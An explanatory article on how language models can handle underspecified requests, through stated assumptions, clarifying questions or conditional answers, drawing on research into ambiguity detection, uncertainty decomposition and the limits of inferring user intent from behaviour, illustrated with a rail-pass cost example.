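# How a language model can state its assumptions when it cannot tell what the user wants

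## Incomplete requests and the ways a model can respond

People often ask language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for answers or recommendations without giving a detail that the right answer depends on. Between people, such omissions usually do no harm. Huang (2025) explains in *Who won the last elections?* that speakers save effort by relying on what the listener already knows about the situation. A model has at best a small part of that background, such as the date, a rough location or some earlier messages, but it must still reply.

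Suppose a user asks whether to buy a yearly rail pass for $600 or single tickets at $12 each, and does not say how often they travel. A ticket covers one journey in one direction; the pass covers every journey for twelve months. Fifty tickets cost $600, so the pass saves money for anyone who makes more than 50 journeys in the year. A commuter who rides both ways on 230 working days would spend $5,520 on single tickets. Someone who visits a relative once a month would spend $288. The user could be either person, and the model has four ways to reply. It can guess silently:

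> Buy the yearly pass. It covers every journey for a year, and you won't have to think about tickets again.

This reply rests on a silent assumption, a reading of the request that the model chooses without telling the user. The advice is good for a commuter, but a monthly visitor who follows it loses $312, and nothing in the reply shows that it was meant for a commuter. In a real case reported by Huang, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct was asked "When did we become a unified country?" and answered for the United States. A German user would spot that mistake at once, but people who ask about an unfamiliar subject often cannot spot a similar one.

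The model can also make the same guess openly:

> I'm assuming you take the train to work most days. If so, the yearly pass is the better buy, because single tickets would cost you far more than $600. If you expect to make fewer than 50 one-way journeys in the next twelve months, single tickets are the better buy.

When a model makes a stated assumption, it tells the user which reading it chose, in words the user can confirm or correct. The user gets an answer straight away but has two more sentences to read. The monthly visitor still has to notice them and act on them.

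A clarifying question, which the model puts to the user before it answers or acts, removes the need to guess:

> About how many one-way train journeys do you expect to make in the next twelve months?

The user now has to do some work and wait for a second reply, and may not know the number. Or the model can give several answers, each with its condition:

> The pass is cheaper if you expect to make more than 50 one-way journeys in the next twelve months, and single tickets are cheaper if you expect to make fewer. At exactly 50, both cost $600.

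This works well for the rail pass because there are only two short answers and one number decides between them. Researchers disagree about how to handle less simple requests. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity*, train models to ask for clarification. They reject guessing arbitrarily, because the guess may miss what the user meant, and listing every valid answer, because there are often too many. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, train a model to write out each interpretation with its answer, so the user doesn't have to reply to a question first. They expect at most five interpretations and acknowledge that a clarifying question may work better when there are more.

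Developers' guidance combines the four ways of responding. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, says that the model should by default attempt the task and mention what further information would help, unless the task is too unclear or a wrong assumption would do too much harm (OpenAI, 2025). If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should answer for Rochester, New York, and invite a correction; OpenAI considers it a mistake to only ask which Rochester the user means. If a user asks who is on the roster of the Giants, the model should ask which team, unless it has stored a note that this user follows San Francisco. The difference is probably that Rochester, New York, is a much safer guess than any one of several popular teams. In a third example, a developer wants a program translated into JavaScript and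 only code in return, so the model states its assumption about where the program will run in a code comment. OpenAI revised the Model Spec on August 18, 2026; the summary of changes in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) does not mention this guidance.

Anthropic's guidance for its model Claude is similar. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) says the model should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but it also lists needless questions during simple tasks as one of the things that make a model annoying. Both companies leave the model to decide whether to ask by weighing how likely each reading is, how serious a mistake would be, and how much a question would inconvenience the user.

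### Language models, ratings and agents

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how probable each possible next piece of text is. It writes by choosing a piece, adding it to the text so far and repeating. Before further training, it continues text but does not reliably answer requests. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example in which the untuned model Llama 3.1 405B Base completes a phrase about the US president in 2006 with the right name, then continues with text about a governor, a senator and an executive order.

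Developers next collect people's ratings of replies and adjust the model to produce more of what the raters prefer. After this and other further training, a model given the same phrase completes it in one short sentence. The ratings may also teach a model to guess, because raters mostly judge one reply at a time and may find even a wrong answer more helpful than a question, as *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024) points out. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) proposes keeping the procedure but having raters judge a question by the final answer it leads to, with ties going to the reply that answered directly.

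An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as search, files or code. Matsnev (2026) warns in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* that a misreading at an early step can carry through all the later ones and end in a confidently wrong result. Questions are also more disruptive here. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *LHAW* that each one interrupts a person who has turned to other work and halts the task until that person replies.

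### Ambiguous, underspecified and underdetermined

A request is what the user asks for, in the user's own words. The intent is what the user wants the reply to achieve. Askell and Carlsmith divide it into the immediate desire, the final goal behind that desire, and background standards that the user would not think to mention. For the rail passenger, these might be a recommendation between two tickets, a lower travel bill, and an answer that does not propose buying a car. A reading is one specific interpretation of what the user meant.

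A request is ambiguous when its words can be understood in more than one way. Saparina and Lapata give the example of the database query "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget may apply to both genres or only to the thrillers, and the two readings produce different lists of films. The user has left nothing out, but the sentence has two possible structures.

The rail-pass question has a different fault. Everyone understands its words in the same way, but it lacks a number that decides the answer. A request is underspecified when it leaves out information needed to choose between materially different answers. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, work with a broader notion, any question whose interpretation needs outside context to settle, and sort such questions into four types:

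- a necessary part is missing ("what's the capital?", with no country named);
- a word or name has several possible referents (the Giants, in football or baseball);
- the perspective or level of detail is open (whether the First World War "broke out" in the political or the military sense);
- the standard is open (the "best" smartwatches, by some unstated measure).

The rail question is of the first type and perhaps also the last, since the better ticket may be the cheaper or the more convenient one.

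Users can supply some missing details more easily than others. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied researchers who asked questions of agents that search the literature and write reports. The paper groups what the researchers left out into scope (such as a period or a population), exact technical terms, and preferences about the answer. A user who leaves out a technical term may not know it, and then asking for it will not help.

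Researchers define "ambiguous" and "underspecified" in different ways. Linguists tend to treat ambiguity as a special case of underspecification. *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?* (2024) counts every ambiguous sentence as underspecified, because some outside information would decide between its readings, but notes that an underspecified sentence may have only one reading. Pu and colleagues treat the two as separate categories. They call a request ambiguous if it allows several complete answers, and underspecified if it allows no correct answer until someone supplies the missing information. The rail question shows that this definition of underspecified is too strict for everyday advice, since a model can answer the question correctly by luck or by stating the condition.

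Both terms describe the request, whereas underdetermined intent describes everything the model can observe. Intent is underdetermined when all of that evidence fits two or more different aims the user could have. An underspecified request need not leave the intent underdetermined. If earlier messages show that the rail passenger commutes daily and wants to cut costs, the model can answer the question with confidence even though the question itself is still incomplete.

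A request can also look complete when it isn't. Suppose the passenger adds that they expect to make 40 journeys, so single tickets would cost $480, which is $120 less than the pass. A user who wants to spend as little as possible should buy single tickets, but one who wants to board any train without thinking about the fare may gladly pay the extra $120. The message is consistent with both aims, and formal proofs show that in some settings, no further observation of a person's choices would distinguish two such aims.

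Pu and colleagues created incomplete instructions by deleting details from clear ones, but some of the results did not look incomplete. For example, "find all users between 18 and 34" becomes "find all users" when the age range is removed. This is a valid task, and nothing in it suggests that the person wanted something narrower. They reasonably filter such cases out of their test set, because an agent that returns every user has followed the instruction as written. In actual use, nobody removes these requests before a model receives them.

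Vague wording, however, can be harmless. Huang distinguishes vagueness from ambiguity. A vague word such as "expensive" has one general meaning whose boundary shifts along a scale, whereas an ambiguous word has separate meanings. If the rail passenger writes that they travel "most days", they may mean four days a week or six, but either way they will pass 50 journeys within a few months. The model can therefore recommend the pass without mentioning the vagueness. But "a few times a month" could put the passenger on either side of that threshold, because two return trips a month make 48 journeys a year and three make 72.

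No request specifies every detail, and none should. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an image generator for a family having breakfast. The user has not said what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the table probably matters more than the food. Which omissions matter depends on the user's aim, which the user often does not state.

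### Doubt about the user and doubt about the facts

A model may also be unsure about facts unrelated to what the user wants. The price of the pass may have risen, or the railway may exclude rush-hour trains from it. The railway's website has this information, but not how often this passenger travels or whether they care more about money or convenience. OpenAI's Model Spec lists ambiguity about the user's intent as a cause of uncertainty, separate from outdated information and gaps in knowledge.

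*Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) has a model sort hard questions by whether retrieving more documents, asking the user, or reasoning for longer would resolve them. In the rail case, the model would need to search for the current price, ask the user for the number of journeys, and work out the break-even point of 50 by division.

*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) shows what happens when an agent confuses the first two. A passenger wants to move to a later flight. One agent sensibly asks about the passenger's preference but also asks for a ticket number it could have looked up, and the task stalls. Another looks up the reservation and the available flights but never asks what "later" means, and books the wrong flight. The agent that succeeds asks about the preference, then checks eligibility and seat availability for itself.

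Li and colleagues turn the distinction into a calculation. The model writes down several readings of the user's goal and estimates, for each one, how probable each next action is. It measures uncertainty by entropy, a quantity that is zero when one action is certain and one bit when two actions are equally likely. The total then splits exactly into two parts:

*total uncertainty = disagreement between the readings + average uncertainty left within a reading*

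Suppose the rail question has two equally likely readings, one in which the passenger commutes and one in which they visit once a month. The model would be certain to recommend the pass under the first reading and single tickets under the second. Averaged over both, it is evenly split between the two tickets, which is one bit of uncertainty. All of that uncertainty comes from disagreement between the readings, so the model should ask the passenger. Now suppose the passenger has said that they commute, but the model has information that the pass may not be valid at rush hour. The model is then evenly split between the two tickets under every reading of the request. The total is again one bit, but the uncertainty lies within each reading, so the model should look up the rules.

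Matsnev describes an online shopping agent whose confidence may be low either because many similar products match or because the user wrote "find me a shirt" and gave no colour or size. The agent should be cautious in the first case and ask a question in the second, but a single confidence score would be the same in both. Matsnev therefore has the agent report separate numbers at each step for its confidence in the action and for how incomplete it judges the request to be.

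The two kinds of doubt are less distinct than in the formula. How often someone takes the train is a fact that the user knows, but an agent that can read the user's calendar or old receipts may estimate it without asking. OpenAI tells its models to check the context and trusted outside sources first, and to ask the user only if doubt remains. Calendars and receipts have limits, though. A passenger who made 400 journeys last year may be about to change jobs, and receipts don't show whether they would pay $120 for convenience.

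The order of the two steps is also debatable. Li and colleagues settle doubts about what the user meant before the agent looks anything up, because what it should look up may depend on the answer. That is true for the later flight. For the rail pass, a quick search first could be better, because if the railway has stopped selling the pass, the number of journeys no longer matters and asking about it would waste the user's time.

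## Why a user's intent often cannot be recovered from the data

In the earlier example, the pass costs $120 more than single tickets for a passenger who expects to make 40 journeys. Two such passengers, Ana and Ben, could send a model the same message. Ana wants the cheaper option and Ben would gladly pay the extra for convenience, but nothing else they have written shows this difference.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, consider two situations that produce the same records with the same probabilities but call for different actions. They prove that any procedure that sees only the record and must pick one action will be wrong at least half the time in at least one of the two situations.

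After reading the record, the model recommends single tickets with some probability *q*. Ana and Ben have the same record, so *q* is the same for both. The model is right for Ana with probability *q* and for Ben with probability at most 1 − *q*. These add up to at most 1, so they cannot both exceed one half. For example, a model that recommends single tickets 70% of the time fails Ana 30% of the time and Ben at least 70% of the time. Further messages make no difference if Ana and Ben would keep writing the same things.

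Real users seldom leave identical records, and small differences between them help the model a little. Suppose 60% of people with Ana's aim mention the price in their message, and 40% of people with Ben's aim do. The model can recommend single tickets to everyone who mentions the price and the pass to everyone else, but it will still be wrong for 40% of each group. Let *d* be the largest difference between the two groups in the probability of any set of messages (here 0.2). The error rate for at least one group is then at least (1 − *d*)/2. If every further message held another independent hint like this, *d* would approach 1 and the model would eventually tell the groups apart.

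The result concerns the user who fares worse, and the average across users can be much better. If 900 of every 1,000 people who send this message want to save money, a model that always recommends single tickets is right 90% of the time but wrong every time Ben asks. Alpay and Alpay name three ways to get around this limit: a reliable statement of what the person prefers, an intervention that makes the two people behave differently, or a good reason to rule out one of the two situations.

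### Inferring goals from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the research field that studies this problem most closely. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward function, which gives a number to each situation or action. The program then learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from someone's policy and looks for the reward function that would explain it. This is useful for tasks such as driving, where people find it hard to describe everything they care about. A chat model informally does something similar when it concludes from a user's past purchases that the user cares about price.

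Inferring people's goals from their behaviour depends on how well they pursue those goals. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call the process that turns a goal into actions a planner. It includes all of a person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions that the goal and the planner produce together. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any behaviour is compatible with any goal, because there is always a planner that would produce that behaviour regardless of the goal.

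Three extreme explanations show the problem. Suppose a passenger bought single tickets all last year:

| Explanation | Value of single tickets | Value of the pass | Decision rule | Purchase | Better ticket for this person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Take the highest value | Single tickets | Single tickets |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Take the lowest value | Single tickets | The pass |
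| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Always buy single tickets | Single tickets | Either |

All three explanations fit the receipts, and they lead to different advice. People commonly fail to choose what they prefer, though it is implausible that the passenger always picks what they like least. The passenger may prefer the pass but keep putting off the application, or may underestimate how often they travel. The receipts cannot show whether buying single tickets was a preference or a mistake.

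Choosing the simplest explanation does not settle which of the three in the table is right. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that describes something. Applying an explanation's planner to its goal reproduces the behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour alone. All three explanations come close to that minimum, because each can be built from the behaviour by adding a short instruction, such as "value whatever the passenger does at 1 and everything else at 0".

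Choosing the simplest explanation also does not distinguish a goal from its opposite. If both the goal and the planner in the correct explanation of someone's behaviour are negated, the behaviour stays the same. The new explanation is barely longer than the correct one, but it attributes the opposite goal to the person.

The correct explanation is probably longer than the three in the table, because it has to describe a real person's errors. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but don't prove it. They mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of those people would have to state the size of the effect and explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Their proofs require a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the correct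 explanation is one character long.

People still routinely judge each other's aims, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. Observing behaviour is not enough to learn these beliefs. A language model presumably absorbs many of them from its training text, in which people often explain what they wanted and why they failed to get it.

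### What more data can and cannot settle

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) assume that the person always acts in the best way for their goal. They distinguish two kinds of ambiguity, one that is harmless and one that goes away with better data.

Representational ambiguity comes mostly from the choice of units. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four situations lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, just as it makes no difference whether the passenger counts in dollars or cents. No experiment can distinguish the two sets of rewards, and there is no need to distinguish them. Amin and Singh also include the case in which every outcome is worth the same, because any behaviour is then optimal.

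Experimental ambiguity arises when two different goals produce the same behaviour in the situation observed. If Ana and Ben each made 200 journeys a year, both would buy the pass, and an observer could not tell from their purchases that they care about different things. The remedy is to observe them in other situations. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can choose the environments freely needs only a small, logarithmic number of them to recover the goal as fully as possible.

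Train fares illustrate how a few offers can be enough to estimate how much someone values something. Suppose we know only that a passenger who makes 40 journeys would pay between $0 and $160 extra for the convenience of a pass. If the railway offers the pass for $560, $80 more than the single tickets, whether the passenger buys it halves the range to $80. Two more well-chosen offers reduce it to $20. A chat model cannot change fares, so the closest it can come is to ask what the passenger would do at a different price.

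Such experiments do not solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because they rely on the passenger choosing well. A passenger who had the opposite goal and always chose the worst option for achieving it would make the same choice at every price.

Even unlimited data can leave more than one reward function possible. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows which ones would remain after infinitely many observations of various kinds. It groups together all the reward functions that would generate the same data. The ambiguity does no harm if every function in the group gives the same result in the intended use. For example, a record of someone acting optimally does not reveal the exact rewards, but it is enough to work out the best behaviour in the same environment.

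Comparisons can leave a more serious gap. If a person ranks options without making mistakes, the ranking shows the order of their preferences but not the strength. Ana and Ben may both rank arriving early above arriving on time, and arriving on time above arriving late. Yet Ana might accept a tight connection with a 10% risk of being late, while Ben would refuse it. A person who sometimes chooses wrongly can reveal more. If mistakes are more frequent when two options are close in value, their frequency shows how close the options are. Skalse and colleagues stress that this works only if the mistakes follow the assumed pattern exactly.

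Intent is even harder to recover when circumstances change. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for many kinds of data, a reward function learned in one environment can be almost entirely unconstrained wherever a new environment responds differently to the same actions. The proof relies on rewards that depend on what happens after an action. As a loose parallel, if an employer paid for a passenger's past trips, the receipts are weak evidence of what the passenger would buy with their own money. Combining different kinds of data narrows the possibilities when each kind leaves different things undetermined, but most of the sources Skalse and colleagues studied leave similar things undetermined within a single environment.

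Whether intent can be recovered also depends on how people make comparisons. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe two short clips, one of a car speeding towards a wall it has not yet hit and one of a car escaping a crash with a scrape. A person who adds up only the damage within each clip would prefer the first, whereas one who judges the quality of the driving would prefer the second. Knox and colleagues prove that infinitely many judgements of the driving identify a goal with the same best actions as the true one, and that judgements of the summed outcomes may not. In their experiment, human preferences were closer to judgements of the driving. Raters comparing chatbot replies may also judge either the outcome or the decision. If a model recommends the yearly pass without saying that it assumed the user commutes,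 a rater who commutes may reward the reply because the guess was right, or mark it down because the model had no grounds for it.

For a chat request, not knowing the user's aim does no harm when every plausible aim leads to the same answer. A passenger who makes 200 journeys should buy the pass whether they resemble Ana or Ben. Alpay and Alpay turn this into an ideal rule: give an answer only if it is the single best action under every set of preferences that fits the evidence, and otherwise return "unresolved". They point out that "unresolved" does not mean the person should postpone the decision, since the person may have good reasons to act now.

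The number of journeys a user will make matters, but the user can usually supply it if the model doesn't know. The hardest case is a user whose past choices may have been mistakes, such as one who asks an agent to renew whatever ticket they had last year. The proofs cover small, formal decision problems, and chat users can also explain what they want in words. But an explanation solves the problem only if it is reliable, and people often give accounts of what they want that are incomplete or change.

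### Why users do not simply say what they want

One reason is that users leave out details that seem obvious to them. Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) collected 653 questions about images from Korean online communities for *What Users Leave Unsaid*. One person had taken a hook off the ceiling and asked how to remove "this", meaning the metal part left behind. Another asked whether there were more than "those 3 baby dragons" without naming the video game. Someone looking at the ceiling or playing the game has no reason to notice what is missing. Experts also leave out details, as when researchers don't specify scope or preferences in their requests to literature-search agents.

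Other users cannot yet put their need into words. Taylor (1967), in *Question-Negotiation and Information-Seeking in Libraries*, interviewed librarians who specialised in technical and scientific questions. Someone who asks for help, Taylor observes, has to describe something they do not know. One inquirer wanted material on "contact terminals", and the librarian suggested spring terminals and then soldered ones before learning that the inquirer meant the wrapped kind. Drawing on earlier work about how questions form, Taylor describes four stages:

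- the visceral need, which may be only a vague dissatisfaction;
- the conscious need, an unclear and rambling description in the person's mind;
- the formalized need, a clear statement of the question;
- the compromised need, the question as the person adapts it to what the library can deliver.

The rail question may be a compromised need. A passenger who is tired of an expensive journey might ask about a yearly pass and single tickets only because the railway's website lists those two. A model could compare the two prices correctly and still miss a discount card that would suit the passenger better. Taylor's librarians tried to work back from the question to the need behind it by asking about the inquirer's purpose and what kind of answer would be acceptable, as well as about the subject.

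Belkin, Oddy and Brooks (1982) argue in *ASK for Information Retrieval* that users of search systems generally cannot specify the information they lack, since they search because they have noticed a gap in their knowledge. The systems of the time looked for the document that most closely matched the request, which assumes that users can specify what they lack. The researchers, who were designing an alternative, interviewed 35 people about their problems and judged that the usual matching method suited only two of them. A chatbot can discuss the problem with the user, but if it answers the first message as written, it also assumes that the user could specify the information they lack.

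People may also want different things at different times. Someone who means to go to bed early may watch one more video at midnight and regret it in the morning, but the viewing history includes only the video. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) examines such inconsistent preferences on platforms that optimise for engagement. The same difficulty arises when a model learns from what users accept or click on. Ben may pick the pass when he is tired of queueing and wish he had the $120 back when he checks his bank account. Neither moment clearly shows his real preference.

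### When there is no settled intent to recover

In some cases the user has no definite preference for the model to recover until someone asks for one. Lichtenstein and Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* collects decades of research on this possibility, much of it about preference reversals. Someone who prefers one option to another should both choose it and put a higher price on it. But people's choices and prices differ systematically, so a person may choose one option and set a higher price on the other. Slovic's article of the same title adds that preferences also shift with the way a problem is described. On this view, people often construct a preference while answering.

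The model's wording could then affect the answer. It could ask Ben whether he would pay $120 extra to never buy a ticket again, or whether he would like to save $120 by buying tickets as he goes. Both questions describe the same choice, and he might say yes to both. A stated assumption can have the same effect. If the model writes "I'm assuming you want to keep costs down", a user who had not thought about it may agree, which would be weak evidence of what they wanted before.

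Some users already have a clear preference. Ana may have a tight budget and know exactly what she can afford, whatever the wording. But when a user has not yet formed a preference, the model cannot improve its guess and can help more by setting out the choice. For the rail passenger, that means stating the extra $120 cost and explaining what it buys.

### How much intent models recover in practice

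Despite these results, people usually understand each other well enough, because they rely on shared conventions that rule out most of the theoretically possible readings. A model can do the same, and it can also use information from earlier chats, similar users or examples in which the goal is known.

Choi and colleagues measured how much models can infer from conventions and pictures. They wrote an explicit version of each of their 653 questions and compared models' scores on both versions. GPT-5's score rose from 48.0% to 57.6% on the explicit version, and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano's rose from 21.2% to 43.0%. The six models they compared gained between about 8 and 22 points, and the larger models gained less, probably because they could already infer more from the picture. A question like "How do I do this?" doesn't name anything a search engine could look for, and when GPT-5 searched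 the web with the original questions, it scored 55.6%, still below its score on the explicit questions without a search.

The gains overstate the effect of unclear intent because the explicit versions also describe what the picture shows, which spares the model some of the work of recognising objects. Low scores on the original questions also do not prove that the intent was underdetermined. Other forum members had answered the questions, and the annotators removed any that they found unclear, so a person with the right background could evidently tell what the user meant.

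The models sometimes lacked that background. When shown orange bags beside a country road, they suggested safety markers or wasp traps, whereas Korean drivers would know that the bags hold sand for winter snow. In a smaller test with 100 English questions, explicit wording raised scores by only 3 to 7 points. Choi and colleagues had another model classify the errors that remained with explicit wording, and it attributed 19.0% of the Korean errors but only 2.7% of the English ones to missing cultural knowledge. Conventions thus work best for users whose habits are well represented in the training data. The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably recognise more.

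Memory of earlier chats can supply a missing detail, such as a daily commute, if the detail is still true and originally came from the user. But a model might have guessed that a passenger commutes and saved the guess as a note. If it later treats the note as the passenger's own statement, it is using its own unstated assumption as evidence. Alpay and Alpay propose that each note include its origin, so that five summaries of one remark still count as one source.

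They also ran a small experiment on this risk. They gave a language model 32 invented cases, each with a yes-or-no question about what someone had said, authorised or done. They asked each question twice, with the options in a different order, for a total of 64 answers. The model got 45 right when the source of each record was labelled. After they added five copies of an assistant-written summary that contradicted the original record, it got 32 right, no better than chance. Removing the assistant's summaries before the model read the records restored the original input, so it again got 45 right. The model was tiny by current standards, with about half a billion parameters, and even without the false summaries its answers changed with the order of the options in 19 of the 32 cases. The experiment is weak evidence about the models people use, but it shows that labelling the source of a note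 may not be enough.

Alpay and Alpay use a counting argument to prove a further limit on summaries. Two histories belong to the same group if every future question should get the same answer for both. If there are *N* groups, a summary that always preserves the right answer needs at least log₂ *N* bits, rounded up. If any one of 20 independent yes-or-no facts about a user might decide a future answer, the summary must hold at least 20 bits. Storing the bits is easy, but someone has to know in advance which distinctions will matter. "Takes the train regularly" may be enough to plan a weekend trip, but it does not show whether the user makes more than 50 journeys a year. A model that can look up the original messages avoids this limit, though it still cannot learn from them what the user never said.

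Personalisation based on similar users fills such gaps with averages, which works if the user resembles the people used for comparison. In the earlier example, the system would be right for 900 passengers out of 1,000, and all 100 errors would affect people like Ben. More data from savers would make the system more confident but no more accurate for Ben.

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a model to predict goals from imperfect behaviour, using examples from many tasks in which the goal is already known. The model does not need a theory of how people plan, because it learns from the examples which goals clumsy or indirect behaviour usually indicates. This responds directly to Armstrong and Mindermann by using known goals to supply the information that behaviour lacks.

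Supervised reward inference works well in simulation. In one test, a robot arm had to pick up and place an object, but the demonstrations showed an arm that only reached towards the target. A robot trained on the inferred goals closed 82% of the distance to the target on average, compared with 90% for a robot trained on the true goals. Methods that imitate the demonstrations made no progress. On an older benchmark with several kinds of flawed decision-maker, supervised reward inference came close to the highest possible score for every kind.

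Schwarzer and colleagues also prove that, with enough data and a sufficiently capable model, the method does as well on average as the observed behaviour allows. It does not separate people who behave identically, so if Ana and Ben send the same message, it would learn an average of their goals, which favours the majority unless the minority has much more at stake. The proof also requires people to behave the same way when they use the model as they did in the training data.

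The method needs many examples. In a harder version of the robot task, where the demonstrations circled the wrong spot, the robot closed 78% of the distance after training on 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled situations each, but only 2% after training on 80 tasks with 100 each. When the labelled situations did not cover everything the robot might do, the model sometimes inferred a goal that the robot could satisfy without doing the task.

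In a simulation, researchers know the users' goals because they chose them. With real users, developers would have to rely on ratings, corrections and later remarks. These signals depend on users noticing that an answer did not suit them and saying so. Schwarzer and colleagues leave learning from such signals to future work. If Ben follows the advice to buy single tickets and never complains, the developers will probably count him as another saver.

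## Noticing that needed information is missing

Ben may never complain about advice that suits Ana, so a model has to look for gaps in a request before it replies. A general procedure has four steps:

1. List or sample several plausible readings of the request.
2. Answer the request under each reading.
3. Group the answers that agree.
4. Flag the request only if materially different answers remain.

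For the original rail question, a model might list a passenger who commutes five days a week, one who commutes four days, one who visits a relative every month and one who takes the train on holiday once a year. The pass is cheaper for the two commuters, and single tickets are cheaper for the others. Because the answer depends on which passenger is asking, the model should flag the request. The assumption that the passenger commutes is load-bearing, meaning the answer would change if it were false, but whether they commute four or five days a week doesn't affect the answer.

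The first step is the weakest, because the procedure only compares readings that the model has thought of. If every reading on the list assumes that Ben wants to save money, the model will not discover that he would pay extra for convenience. The last step also takes judgement. At 49 journeys, single tickets cost $588, and many people would not consider a $12 saving material.

### Measuring disagreement with simulated users

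Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, turn part of this procedure into a score. In their method, IntentSim, the model writes one clarifying question about the request, then plays the user and answers it ten times. A smaller language model groups the replies that mean the same thing. The share of replies in each group serves as the estimated probability *p* of that reading, and the score is the entropy of these shares:

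*H = −Σ p log₂ p*

Suppose the model asks how often the passenger travels. Seven simulated users say they commute and three say they travel occasionally. The entropy of their answers is −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3, or about 0.88 bits. If all ten say they commute, the entropy is 0. In one of Zhang and Choi's own examples, a user asks how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has. 80% of the simulated replies were about awards won and 20% were about nominations, so the entropy is 0.72 bits.

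High entropy in the users' replies does not matter if every reply leads to the same answer. Suppose five simulated passengers commute to an office and five to a university. The entropy is 1 bit, higher than in the seven-to-three case, but all ten should buy the pass. If the model groups the final recommendations instead of the replies, the entropy is 0. Zhang and Choi avoid this problem by assuming that each reply to the clarifying question leads to a different final answer, which is often untrue of everyday advice.

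Low entropy can also be misleading. If one in ten people who send a message wants what Ben wants, ten simulated users will include nobody like Ben about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), even if the simulation matches real users perfectly. In practice, the simulated users reflect the model's own beliefs about who is asking.

Zhang and Choi do not want a model to ask about every ambiguity. "She's from Boston" could refer to Boston, Georgia, but it rarely does. They tested whether a score can predict which answers clarification would improve, using GPT-3 and two Llama 2 models on questions, translations and judgements about whether one sentence follows from another. For each of four scoring methods, they measured how often it ranked a request that would benefit from clarification above one that would not. One of the methods, IntentSim, scored between 0.50 and 0.63, where chance is 0.5. It was the best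 of the four in four of the six combinations of task and model.

Its best result came from GPT-3 on factual questions, where clarifying the 30% of questions with the highest entropy achieved 49% of the improvement from clarifying all of them, compared with 30% for choosing questions at random. However, a simpler method that samples answers directly and measures their entropy did equally well on these questions. The clarifying questions came from a separate system that had access to the possible readings, so a model's own questions would probably help less.

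Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, group the possible readings of a question by their answers. For example, the answer to "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. In their method, the model lists possible answers several times, rewrites the question to fit each answer, and then answers each rewritten question repeatedly. An answer stays on the list only if the model reliably reaches it again. If two or more answers remain, the question is ambiguous for that model.

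The check removes many of the unfounded interpretations that smaller models generate, but it helps stronger models less. For ambiguous database requests, asking GPT-5.5 once for all plausible answers scored 52.0 on a 100-point scale that rewards complete and correct lists, while the full method scored 48.6.

Tang and colleagues count only the answers that a model has learned, so the question would count as clear for a model that has learned only about the 2016 film. By this standard, most earlier detectors, including IntentSim, did about as well as random guessing. But the standard is too narrow for deciding when to state an assumption. A user who meant the 1967 film would still benefit from the words "in the 2016 film", and a model may have learned that an older film exists without learning its cast. The rail question does not have this difficulty, because the model can work out the cheaper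 ticket for any number of journeys.

### What models notice when asked and what they do when answering

A model that can detect missing information may still not look for it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of real search questions that annotators had checked for multiple meanings. The annotators had labelled 575 of the questions ambiguous and 425 clear. A question about who played Annie, for example, is ambiguous because it could refer to the film from 1982, 1999 or 2014.

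Su and Cardie first asked each model whether the question was ambiguous. In a separate test they just asked the question, and another model checked whether each response contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. They ran both tests with and without Wikipedia passages retrieved for the question. The table gives percentages, and the first two columns of figures are from the test without passages.

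| Model | Flags ambiguous questions | Flags clear questions | Asks about ambiguous questions, no passages | Asks about ambiguous questions, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2 | 60.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3 | 49.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2 | 41.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
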